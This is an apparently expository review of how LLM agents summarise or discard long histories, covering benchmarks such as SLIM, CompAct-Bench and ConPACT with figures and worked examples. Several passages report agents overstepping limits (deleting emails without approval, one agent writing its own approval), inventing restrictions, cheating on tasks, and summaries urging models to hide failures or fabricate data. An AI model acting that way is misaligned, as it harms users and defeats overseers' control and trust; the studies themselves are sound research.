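Yen and colleagues built a system called SLIM that keeps the history short in the first place. Its search tool returns only titles, addresses and short excerpts. If a result looks promising, the agent opens it with a separate tool, which returns the section that best matches a stated need. After every 50 turns, the agent's own model summarises the whole conversation. With o3, SLIM's results on 300 BrowseComp questions were:

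| Most calls allowed | Correct | Calls made | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.7% | 8.7 | $0.06 |
| 25 | 32.7% | 20.7 | $0.19 |
| 50 | 45.0% | 36.0 | $0.52 |
| 100 | 53.3% | 57.4 | $0.91 |
| 150 | 56.0% | 75.9 | $1.24 |

For about the same cost as SLIM's largest budget, Search-o1, which fetches every page it finds, scored 48.3% and made 306 calls.

Most of SLIM's advantage probably comes from its tools rather than its summaries. Under the published algorithm, a run limited to 50 calls ends before the first summary, and SLIM already scored 45.0% at that limit. With a limit of ten calls, SLIM scored more than twice as high as the ReAct-style agent that received full pages.

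Yen and colleagues didn't test SLIM without summaries at the higher limits, but they did test more frequent summaries with o4-mini. It scored 50% with a summary every 50 turns and 40% with one every 25, a difference of only five questions out of 50.

They also used o3 to look for errors in the runs, comparing systems at similar cost. When SLIM gave a wrong answer, 19.0% of the claims in its explanation had no support in anything it had retrieved, compared with 46.8% for Search-o1. SLIM also declined to answer far more often (27.7% of questions against 4.3%), so its rate of unsupported claims is based on fewer wrong answers.

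In 30.7% of SLIM's runs, the correct answer appeared in a tool result but the agent didn't give it. These runs make up about 70% of those it got wrong. A name can appear on a page without any sign that it is the answer, so not all of these misses were obvious. The analysis doesn't show how often a summary had left out the answer.

### Agents that learn to write their own summaries

ReSum's training does not change the summariser. *ContextPilot* (2026) describes a method called SUPO, which jointly trains the agent's model to search and to write the summaries. This lets the model learn which details it will need later. But according to *Self-Credit* (2026), SUPO gives every part of a run the same credit, so it penalises a good summary if a later search goes wrong. In *ECHO* (2026), the model carries forward the latest three turns and up to eight earlier ones that it chooses, without rewriting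 them.

*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that writes its own summaries also determines what it will read later. If an update makes its summaries worse, the model searches from worse information, gets lower rewards and learns from poorer examples. Summaries also get little of the training signal because they are short. If they make up 10% of the text the model writes, they get only about 10% of the signal.

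FoldAct calculates separate losses for summaries and actions. A summary receives a reward of 0.2 if the run succeeds and a penalty of 0.2 if the model wrote it with no information to summarise. The reward doesn't depend on which details the summary kept, so a poor summary can still receive it if the run succeeds by luck.

FoldAct also penalises the model when its choices after reading the summary differ from those it would make with the full history. Training collapsed at step 173 without this penalty and remained stable with it. The penalty made each step take almost ten times as long (934 seconds instead of 98), because the model has to process the full history again. It had little consistent effect on accuracy. The share of exactly right answers rose from 26.7% to 29.5% on HotpotQA and fell from 29.2% to 29.0% on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

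*AgentFold* (2025) lets the agent vary how much of its history it condenses at once. Its context holds the question, several blocks of condensed history and the latest step in full. At every step, the model has to decide what to fold into a block before it makes the next call. In return, it can keep a detailed record of one finding and reduce a long dead end to a sentence, so not every fact has to be summarised repeatedly along with everything else.

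### Training a summariser to preserve the history

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, train a separate summariser with only 2 billion parameters. They don't need correct answers or model summaries for this. They hide about half of the old history, and a second model tries to reconstruct the hidden parts from the summary and the text that remains visible. A third model then compares the reconstruction with the original. The reward for a summary *S* is

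*R*(*S*) = average(recall + precision) − 0.1 × length of *S* / maximum length.

Recall is the share of the hidden content that the second model recovers, and precision is the share of its reconstruction that is correct. Suppose a summary of half the maximum length gives a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.80. After a length penalty of 0.05, its reward is 0.60 + 0.80 − 0.05 = 1.35. If doubling the length raises recall only to 0.63 and leaves precision unchanged, the reward falls to 0.63 + 0.80 − 0.10 = 1.33, so the extra detail isn't worth including.

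The reward treats a failed search as no less worth preserving than the key piece of evidence. Even so, the training helped. On DeepSearchQA, Qwen3.5-35B performed as follows with each kind of history:

| History available to the agent | F1 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | $0.170 |
| Summary by SumOne | 0.48 | $0.038 |
| Summary by the agent's own model | 0.44 | $0.044 |
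| Summary by the untrained 2B model | 0.29 | $0.031 |
| Recent history only | 0.16 | $0.047 |

SumOne cut the cost by 78% and lowered F1 by 0.04. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of software repairs completed fell from 63% to 59%. The paper's text gives the cost there as 58% of the full-history cost, but the figures in its table work out at 25%. An operator who uses caching would probably save less than these figures suggest. They leave out cache discounts, which would help the full-history agent most because it re-reads the most text.

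The effect also depends on the agent. On DeepSearchQA, SumOne lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's F1 from 0.74 to 0.66 but raised GPT-6 Luna's from 0.38 to 0.46. An operator would need to test SumOne with the model they plan to use, especially if that model already handles long histories well.

### Discarding everything

The simplest alternative to summarising is to delete the history and start again from the question. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares the two methods on BrowseComp, applying each once the agent has used 80% of its 128,000-token window. The model scored 51.4% with neither method, 60.2% with summaries and 67.6% when it discarded all previous tool calls and results.

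If discarding the history works better than summarising it, the model could probably have answered many of these questions but started badly. More than 20% of the test runs exceeded the context window. Suppose the share was 25% and the other runs were unaffected. A 16.2-point rise in the score would then mean that about two-thirds of the overflowing runs reached a correct answer after starting again. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) suggests that overflow often means the agent chose a poor search plan early. A summary can carry that plan forward, for example by presenting a wrong candidate as the best lead, whereas starting again lets the agent choose a different plan.

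Discarding can also lead to more searching. On 200 BrowseComp questions, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports scores of 66.0% with discarding and 57.0% with summaries, but the discarding agent took 302 steps, compared with 131 for the summarising agent. The extra steps could explain the nine-point difference. Extra steps are a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's result, since its summarising agent already averaged 364 steps.

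Discarding the history and starting again suits BrowseComp because the agent needs only one short answer and can easily check it. DeepSearchQA's F1 score penalises missing items, so an agent that deletes its findings may have to collect them all again. That may be why keeping only recent history did so badly in the SumOne tests. Discarding the history also helps less on questions that need a long chain of searches. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), discarding the history and checking the final answer together added 14.0 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on the paper's harder questions, where the score reached 16.8%.

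An agent can also combine condensing with discarding. In *GLM-5* (2026), the harness first condenses all but the most recent rounds, then discards everything if the context still exceeds 32,000 tokens. The combination beat discarding alone at every budget tested and reached 75.9% on BrowseComp.

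## What a search loses when its history is cut to a tenth

A summary often raises an agent's score by letting it search for longer, so it is hard to tell from the score how much information the summary preserved. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds the length of the search fixed. It replaces the history with a summary once, partway through a search that had ended in the right answer, and allows the agent only as many further turns as the original search took.

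### Cutting a successful run

Chen and colleagues kept the BrowseComp questions that a search agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 got right in all three attempts. This filter is strict, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes success on every attempt as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do. Dropping runs of fewer than eight turns left 79 questions. They built a set of 96 software repairs from SWE-bench in the same way, along with 25 office tasks from a private collection.

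For each question, they took one successful run and cut it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. The model being tested, called the compactor, summarized everything the agent had written and read up to that point. Whichever model wrote the summary, Claude Opus 4.8 continued from it and the original question. If the successful run took *T* turns and the cut came after turn *b*, the agent had *T* − *b* turns left, so a 41-turn run cut after turn 10 left 31. Running out of turns counted as a failure.

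The retention ratio is the summary's length in characters divided by that of the history it replaces. Chen and colleagues set it at 10%. Models rarely hit a requested length, so the harness sent each summary back for trimming or small additions, up to 30 times, until the ratio was between 9.7% and 10.3%. About 86% of the summaries ended up in that range, so no compactor gained much by writing more than the others. In ordinary compaction, the harness requests a summary only once, whereas Claude Opus 5 needed almost 12 calls per summary under this procedure.

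### Search scores fall while coding scores rise

With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the agent answered 62.0% of the search questions, the best result among twelve compactors. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed with 57.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.9% and Kimi K3 with 50.6%. Qwen 3.7 Plus and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro came last with 31.6% each, and the average was about 43%. The 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 51.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over Gemini could be chance, but its lead over the bottom two is too large to be chance.

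The uncertainty may be greater than the paper suggests, because each published score may come from one continuation per summary rather than the average of three that Chen and colleagues describe. All twelve search scores equal a whole number of questions out of 79, but averages of three would often include a fraction of a question.

The timing of the cut mattered as much as the choice of compactor. In the table, "neither" means that the agent continued with no history and no summary, though in coding it kept the files as they were at the cut.

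| Cut at | Average search history | Search turns left, roughly | Search with summary | Search with neither | Coding with summary | Coding with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8,200 tokens | 23 | 52.9% | 26.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 15,800 tokens | 14 | 42.6% | 15.4% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 29,300 tokens | 8 | 34.6% | 7.4% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to where each agent stores its progress. A coding agent writes its progress into files, so if the summary leaves out an edit, the agent can open the file and see it. A search agent changes nothing outside the model's context, so it loses track of the pages it has read and the candidates it has ruled out unless the summary mentions them.

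The coding tests support this. After a late cut, the agent with no history and no summary completed 71.9% of the repairs when it kept its half-finished files and 15.6% when it had to start from the original ones. With a summary, the agent completed 86.9% of the repairs in which it had edited a file before the cut and 53.0% of the others. Some of that difference may be because the agent would have begun editing sooner on easier repairs.

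*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in much longer runs, in which agents wrote software, reproduced research papers or trained small models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although the lower threshold meant many more compactions. Salle and colleagues attribute this largely to the agents' progress staying on disk. A compaction method that works for a coding agent therefore may not work for a search agent.

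The fall in search scores, from 52.9% after an early cut to 34.6% after a late one, is weaker evidence that late summaries are worse. The summary added 26 points after the early cut and 27 after the late one, and an agent with neither history nor summary lost about as many points between the two. The score fell mainly because the agent had fewer turns left to recover what the summary had lost.

A late summary should add more than an early one, however, because there is more progress to pass on. Assuming the agent would have answered every question correctly with its full history, the summaries closed 36% of the gap between the score without a summary and a perfect score after an early cut, 32% after a middle cut and 29% after a late one. This share falls as the cut comes later, but much more gently than the scores suggest.

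### The missing comparison

Chen and colleagues use 100% as the baseline because the agent had answered every question correctly in all three attempts. But they never continued the runs from the point of the cut with the full history, and there are two reasons to expect that such runs would score below 100%.

Keeping only the questions an agent answers correctly in all three attempts also keeps some on which it was lucky. Suppose the agent gets half the questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 60% of the time. About 86% of the easier questions and 22% of the harder ones would pass the filter. On a fourth attempt at the questions that passed, the agent would succeed only 88% of the time, even without compaction. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent that attempted each task five times passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

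The turn limit probably matters more. It equals the number of turns that one successful run needed. If a repeat from the same point is equally likely to take more or fewer turns, about half the repeats would reach the limit before finishing, even with the full history. Of the failed searches, 91.6% ran out of turns. So the agent may have been on its way to many of the answers the benchmark counts as lost.

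Chen and colleagues reply that, among questions cut at the same point, those with more turns left did not clearly score higher. This doesn't settle the matter, because a question with 30 turns left is also one that took the original agent 30 more turns to answer, so the larger allowance gives no more slack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a run can fail after compaction for unrelated reasons, and recommends paired runs to check whether compaction was the cause. Here, the natural pair would be two continuations from the same cut with the same turn limit, one with the full history and one with the summary.

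The missing baseline weakens the estimate of the loss more than it weakens the comparison between compactors. All twelve compactors faced the same questions and limits, and the best beat the worst by 30 points, so their summaries clearly differ in how much they help the agent.

The 10% ratio is also severe for histories this short. An average early history shrinks from 8,200 tokens to about 820, and an average late one from 29,300 to about 2,900. Either full history would easily fit in a current model's context window. Chen and colleagues asked three models for summaries at ratios from 5% to 80%, but only to check whether the models could hit the requested length. They ran no searches from those summaries, so it is unknown how many of the lost answers a 20% summary would have saved.

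### Omission and distortion

The paper used GPT-5.6 Sol to list what an agent would need from each history in order to continue, about 28 items on average, and to check each summary against that list. The summaries kept 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Sol was also one of the twelve compactors, but it wasn't told which model had written each summary. People reviewed a sample of its labels, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with Sol.

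Sol sorted the harmful errors into six overlapping types. The table shows how often each type occurred in failed runs, with search, coding and office work combined. A run failed early if it ended before it ran out of turns, usually with a wrong answer.

| Error | What the summary does | Early failures | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | Leaves out an important fact, piece of evidence or identifier | 47.8% | 48.8% |
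| Factual distortion | Contradicts the evidence in the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Premature commitment | States an open hypothesis as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Lost resolution | Drops or reopens a question the agent had settled | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Progress or state loss | Misreports what is done and what remains | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Constraint or goal distortion | Changes or loses a requirement | 25.4% | 24.3% |

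Chen and colleagues see two ways a summary can make a run fail. When a summary omits something, the agent repeats the work and runs out of turns. In failed runs with a critical omission, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work than in other failed runs. When a summary distorts something, the agent acts on wrong information and may answer too soon. Acting on an unproven guess was 10.5 points more common after a distorted goal, 7.3 after a distorted fact and 5.2 after a premature commitment.

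These are associations, and the evidence is better for the omission pathway than for the distortion pathway. There are only about 70 early failures, so a ten-point difference between the table's columns could be chance. Premature commitment is the error that should best explain hasty answers, but it has the weakest of the three links with acting on a guess. Sol's comparison also covers only failed runs. If successful runs started from summaries with just as many errors, the errors would explain much less.

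One of the questions that Chen and colleagues describe in detail shows how an omission can happen. It asks for the name of a yacht that a seabird attacked off New Zealand in 2014. After seven turns, the agent had identified the bird as a spotted shag and was reading spam pages that named the yacht as "Peregrine". One spam listing contained the right name, "Seeker 1". The agent had warned in its notes that the pages were spam, and nine of the twelve summaries left out "Seeker 1". The other three either grouped it with the spam or listed it as an unproven alternative. No continuation searched for it, and all of them ran out of turns.

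The continuations had only three turns, though. The original agent didn't follow up the spam listing either. It found the yacht in a bird society's newsletter, and at least two of the continuations had reached a listing for that newsletter when they ran out of turns. One more turn might have helped them more than knowing the missing name.

### The school with a Latin name

In the clearest example of distortion, the agent must name a girls' school that was combined with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school. The new school has a Latin name, and its town's history goes back to the second half of the 19th century. The answer is the Convent of Our Lady of Mercy, which became part of Veritas College (*veritas* is Latin for "truth") in Springs, South Africa, in 1992.

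The cut came after ten turns of searching. In the tenth, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, formed in 1991 from St Ann's College for girls and a Christian Brothers' school for boys. The date and the merger fit the question, but Emmanuel is a Hebrew name, and Chen and colleagues judge that Warrnambool isn't the young town the question describes. The original agent didn't accept Emmanuel and searched for 31 more turns, rejecting another college because it had combined three schools, and eventually found Veritas.

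The twelve compactors all read the same search result and gave it very different standing:

- GLM 5.3 Flash put Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified". Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro described Emmanuel as a name of Latin origin and reported that all the main points matched. From each of these summaries, the agent made a brief check and answered "St Ann's College" on its second turn.
- Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and others noted that Emmanuel is Hebrew. The agent then abandoned Emmanuel but often settled on Columba Catholic College in Charters Towers, the same three-school merger that the original agent had rejected. Working from Kimi's summary, it ruled out Columba on its second turn and submitted Columba's girls' school on its twenty-second.
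- Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the leads without endorsing any. The agent rejected Columba, tried the word *Veritas* and had the right answer by its seventh turn.
- Claude Opus 5 recorded its doubts about Emmanuel and named other schools worth checking. The agent rejected two of them and answered correctly after 22 turns, but only because it had found a web page that reproduced the test question.

Two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and one of those successes is weak evidence. Anthropic scanned the runs for leaked answers in its own BrowseComp tests of Opus 5's teamwork, and marked any it found as wrong. All ten failures ended with at least nine turns unused, so the turn limit can't explain them.

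In all twelve summaries, the compactors also treated one of the original agent's guesses as part of the question. On its second turn, the agent guessed that the town might be a gold-rush town and added the phrase to a query. Its queries mentioned gold again on six of the next seven turns. This fits an observation in *You don't need long context* (2026) that summaries tend to overemphasise whatever a run repeats, whether or not it matters later.

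The design of the test probably contributed. The published request to the compactor contains only the history and an instruction to condense it, so the compactors apparently never saw the question and had to infer the clues from the agent's queries. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro's summary gives the goal as finding a prize winner, but the question asked for one of that winner's co-authors. Adding the question to the request would be easy, but it might not be enough, because the agent had the question when it continued and still treated the gold rush as one of the clues.

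The false clue led several continuations to Charters Towers, a gold-rush town, and so to the wrong college. But it helped the agent working from Gemini's summary, leading it to consider South African mining towns and so to reach Springs.

The request lists "key facts, decisions, tool call results" and other context for compactors to keep, but has no instruction to record how certain anything is. ReSum's rule against uncertain information might have kept Emmanuel out of the summaries. Summaries can also turn guesses into instructions. In 29 of 35 failed runs in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the agent caused the failure by carrying out an entry in the summary.

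### When the agent stops

An agent can also stop too soon after an accurate summary. One question concerns a journalist whose article mentions a physical therapist. The therapist wrote a study with two others, and the agent must say which of the three presented education sessions at a particular annual conference. The cut came after 46 turns, most of them spent on the wrong journalist, and all twelve summaries reported this accurately. Every time, the agent soon dropped that journalist and found both the right one and the therapist, David Krause.

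In eleven of the twelve continuations, the agent then assumed that the study was by Krause and two frequent co-authors and picked one of the three. It answered after 29 to 70 of the 140 available turns. The original agent had kept looking until it found an archived list of presenters. The list included Nathan Hellyer, another of Krause's co-authors, but none of those three. Only the continuation from DeepSeek V4 Pro's summary found the list and answered correctly.

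Chen and colleagues conclude that the summaries lost the original search's unwritten rule of testing a promising chain of clues before answering. But the original agent made that test more than 100 turns after the cut, so it was not in the history being summarised. Another possible cause is the message that the harness adds after every summary, with instructions to verify pending leads and to finish when the agent has "a confident final answer". Continuing the search with the full history and the same message would help to distinguish the effect of the message from that of the summary.

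In the published figures, early stopping also appears to be rare in search and concentrated in a few questions. With one continuation per summary, about 540 searches failed, and roughly 45 of them stopped early. Ten of the early stops were on the school question and eleven were on the physical-therapist question.

Running out of turns was far more common, and an indecisive summary can contribute to that. In a question about a clinical trial, the agent had found an article that matched a rare clue but had eight authors instead of seven, so the agent had already decided to look for a different one. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three said the article had been rejected and one only listed the mismatch, and all four led to the right answer. The other eight treated the article as a possible match, for example by suggesting that one author might not count. Five of those eight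 continuations used up all 39 turns, many of them on the rejected article or related trials. With only twelve runs the difference could be chance, but counting preserved facts would not have revealed it, because every summary included the number of authors.

Summaries also tended to make agents run longer in Xia and colleagues' search tests. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) saw longer runs with summaries in software repair. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries, 50 with its full history and 44 when the harness hid old tool results but kept the agent's reasoning. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 15% longer with summaries than with the full history. A smaller Qwen model didn't show the pattern. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise prompt the agent to stop.

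A summary can also shorten a search by helping the agent find the answer sooner. Successful continuations in CompAct-Bench used a median of 55% of the turns that the original run had needed from the same point. This overstates the saving, because the limit excludes continuations that would have taken longer than the original, but some of the savings were large. One agent had spent 145 turns looking for an article about a literary critic without opening two search results that pointed to the critic and the article. When GPT-5.6 Sol condensed the history, its summary included both results, named the article's probable publisher and marked the answer as unconfirmed. The agent then confirmed the answer in three turns, where the original run had needed 49.

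## Invented plans and lost instructions in summaries

The CompAct-Bench tests showed that a compactor can present an open guess as settled. Three other studies from 2026 look more closely at what compactors add to summaries and what they drop. Two use tasks in simulated phone and office applications rather than web search. The third includes long web searches, chats and other sessions that involve tools.

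### Plans without a source

Compactors usually have to do more than record what happened. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* collects 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them call for decisions or next steps. To supply these, the compactor has to reason about the task, and its conclusions go into the same text as the facts.

To see how much of this reasoning had a basis, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications for things such as messages, payments and music. The same model wrote the summaries, using the prompt from OpenClaw, an open agent system. A judge model, Jev, then estimated how likely each summary entry was to contain information from a tool result or the previous summary. The researchers counted entries that scored below 50% as having no source.

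| Heading in the summary | Entries | No source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

An entry can lack a source without being invented. The user's instruction doesn't count as a source, because the agent can still see it after compaction. OpenClaw automatically copies that instruction into the pending requests of every summary, so about half of the entries under that heading are the user's real request.

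Jev also misses many real sources, so the researchers treat these shares as upper bounds. They had other models label a sample of 300 decisions and open tasks, and Jev found a source for only 64.2% of the entries that had one. The published percentages imply that about 53 entries in the sample had no source, while Jev would have marked about 136 as having none. Open tasks made up half the sample, so even if all 53 were open tasks, only about 35% of the open tasks would lack a source, roughly half the share in the table.

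A smaller bias runs in the other direction. The previous summary counts as a source, so an invented entry counts as sourced once the compactor copies it into the next summary. But only 20.5% of the decisions and open tasks without a source reappeared in the next summary. Each summary still contained about four unsourced entries of these kinds, so the compactor was mostly writing new ones.

### From a summary entry to a mistake

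In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The compactor recorded the open task as "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message", which had the right friend and list but left out the condition that determined which titles to send. The agent then sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend had not asked for.

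After setting aside nine runs on a faulty task, the researchers traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in its summary. No tool result supported 22 of these entries, and a tool result contradicted another three. The most common problem, in 15 runs, was an entry that changed the meaning of the user's instruction. In five others, the compactor had added something for the agent to report. One agent only had to refund a payment, but it submitted the transaction number as an answer when the task didn't require an answer.

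Nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task. Counting each kind of error once per task template, the agent followed a summary entry in 15 of 19 cases. The larger problem is that the study doesn't compare failed runs with successful ones, in which agents presumably carry out summary entries too. Agents can also misread a task without any summary. On AppWorld's test tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 15.9% of runs with its full history and 23.2% with summaries, so compaction probably accounts for only about a third of the failures.

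### Removing entries without a source

Source-judged compaction removes such entries before the agent sees them:

1. The compactor writes its usual summary.
2. A program splits the summary into entries and uses keyword search to find related passages in the tool results.
3. Jev scores every entry against those passages and the previous summary.
4. The program deletes entries that score below 50% and leaves the others unchanged.
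5. The agent continues from the shortened summary, which also serves as the previous summary at the next compaction.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in all three runs. OfficeBench is a set of tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Tasks and model | Full history | Summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
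| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The gains range from 15 tasks out of 168 in the first row to two out of 95 in the last. Average success per run rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three of the settings and fell by 1.0 in the fourth. The judge adds less than a fifth of a cent to the cost of each task, but its quality matters. When the agent's own model judged the entries instead of Jev, results were worse than with no pruning in three of the four settings.

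Pruning probably works because deleting the compactor's version of the task sends the agent back to the user's own words. For example, one user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The compactor recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the meditation line in two of three runs. When that entry was pruned, the agent read the original instruction and changed the answer for meditation to "no" in all three runs. Pruning does not work by removing mostly false statements, since 90.6% of the entries without a source in the labelled sample were correct, compared with 92.2% of those with one.

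Pruning therefore works only if the agent still has the instruction. It can also remove a helpful interpretation of that instruction. In another task, the compactor had correctly written that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients, but pruning removed this note. GPT-5.6 Luna inferred the restriction again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs.

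### Invented permissions and restrictions

Some invented entries concern what the agent is allowed to do. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open models simulated office and coding tasks with a ledger of permitted actions. On tasks reserved for testing, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction the ledger did not support. Invented approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3% of their summaries, respectively. These rates are far lower than the shares of entries without a source because Chu counted only false statements about permissions. They may also be underestimates, since the readers saw only summaries that a program had flagged.

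False approvals were rare but harmful. When Chu replaced them with neutral filler and reran the agents from the same point, runs with an unauthorised action fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu combined two sets of runs for this comparison after seeing the results, and in a later set the number fell only from 17 to 11 out of 48. The agents never saw the user's request again after compaction, which probably made them rely more on the summary.

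Invented restrictions often began before compaction, when the agent guessed that an ordinary action might need approval. The sentence "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt encouraged this. Chu replaced it with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. On test tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents requested necessary approvals about as often as before. The new sentence is safe only if the rules or the request name every action that needs approval.

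Larger models can write worse instructions to themselves. Chu cites an OpenAI report that some compaction summaries written during reinforcement learning included instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

### Instructions that disappear

Compactors also drop users' instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with a test called ConPACT. They put one of 15 instructions into the first user message of a long history, usually about 100,000 tokens, and then compacted the history. The instructions govern how the agent works, such as citing primary sources or showing a draft before sending it. GPT-5.4 checked whether each summary still stated the instruction.

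On average, only 17% of the instructions survived, but this figure combines very different methods. Two methods that only select old text kept almost none of the instructions. Three open models averaged about 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%.

The results on research trajectories matter most for search agents. Each trajectory begins with a question, followed by a long series of web searches. In the table, the "general" prompt asks for anything useful for continuing the task, and the "structured" prompt has a section for the user's constraints. After compaction, gpt-oss-120b chose between two responses, only one of which followed the instruction.

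| Compactor and prompt | Instruction kept | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, general | 1.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general | 3.6% | 54.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general | 8.4% | 53.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general | 26.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, structured | 98.0% | 85.7% |

With no instruction, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant response 49.1% of the time, so it did only slightly better than chance with most of these summaries. It complied 70.7% of the time when the instruction was at the start of a full, uncompacted history, so some of the problem comes from the length of the history rather than from compaction. When the instruction came directly after the summary, it complied about 96% of the time.

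GPT-5.4-mini's score of 98.0% suggests that a capable compactor can keep an instruction if the prompt has a place for it. But on chat histories, only 6.7% of instructions survived with the same structured prompt, compared with 28.3% with the general one. Wang and colleagues built these histories by joining many separate conversations, so the compactor may have reasonably treated an instruction from the first one as no longer relevant. GPT-5.4-mini's histories were about 220,000 tokens long, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the open models.

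The summaries were also, on average, only about 0.5% as long as the 100,000-token histories (a 182-fold reduction), compared with 10% in CompAct-Bench. When the researchers compacted only 10,000 tokens of a tool-using session, the summaries retained about 90% of the instructions. They were roughly the same length as before, but had much less other text to cover.

Many search agents could avoid the loss of instructions measured on research trajectories. In ConPACT, the summary replaces everything, including the question that contained the instruction. ReSum's harness gives the agent the original question again after every compaction, which would preserve any instruction in that question. Instructions that a user adds later could still be lost.

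The problem is milder in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints from 44 sessions and found 81% of them in the next summary. Compactors dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. This may be because compactors mainly keep what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can finish a program without remembering that the user wanted one file left untouched.

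Such losses may not show up in a benchmark score. In one of Salle and colleagues' software tasks, the first summary was missing, on average, about one of the three rules against cheating, and the tenth was missing about two. They can't attribute the cheating to compaction, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

### Emails deleted without permission

Wang and colleagues also tested what an agent does after losing an instruction. They modelled the experiment on a user's report that an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails without approval. A gpt-oss-120b agent had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but the user told it "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but did not approve any deletions.

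No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. They did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it was missing. These sessions are weaker evidence than 100 independent ones would be, because the researchers continued each of 20 compacted histories five times with slightly different wording.

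Even without compaction, the agents might have started deleting emails once they were further through the inbox. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction partly tests this. With the same summaries and mailboxes, it lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction probably caused many of the deletions. *Governance Decay* (2026) also reports prohibited actions after compaction had removed safety constraints.

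The 13 remaining sessions show that preserving an instruction does not ensure that the agent follows it. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same response. A harness that blocked the tool until the user approved would have prevented both.

### Keeping instructions outside the summary

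Compactors lose instructions when they summarize, so Wang and colleagues store the instructions separately. After each user message, the small model Qwen3.5-9B checks for instructions that should apply to the rest of the session and adds them to a list. The harness places the whole list after every summary, so no compactor can shorten it.

On the research trajectories, this list contained 95.1% of the instructions. Compliance rose from 53.7% to 96.3%, about the same as when the researchers inserted the instruction themselves. In chats, the list contained 90.3% of the instructions, whereas explicitly asking for them in the compaction prompt had raised retention to at most 37.6%.

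As described, the list only grows, so it would still contain "don't act until I tell you to" after the user had approved the deletions, and the agent would have to work out which message took priority. The list also doesn't preserve facts the agent found during its search, because the small model reads only what the user wrote.

### Losing track of a finished task

An agent can also lose track of its progress in a task. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared summaries with a simpler method that drops the oldest turns. They ran MiniMax-M3 on 147 AppWorld tasks with context limits of about 16,000, 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 tokens. Two of the researchers also worked on the source-judged compaction study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

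At the three larger limits, keeping recent history worked as well as summarising or slightly better. At 2,000 tokens, 72.8% of runs succeeded with summaries, compared with 42.2% with recent history. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

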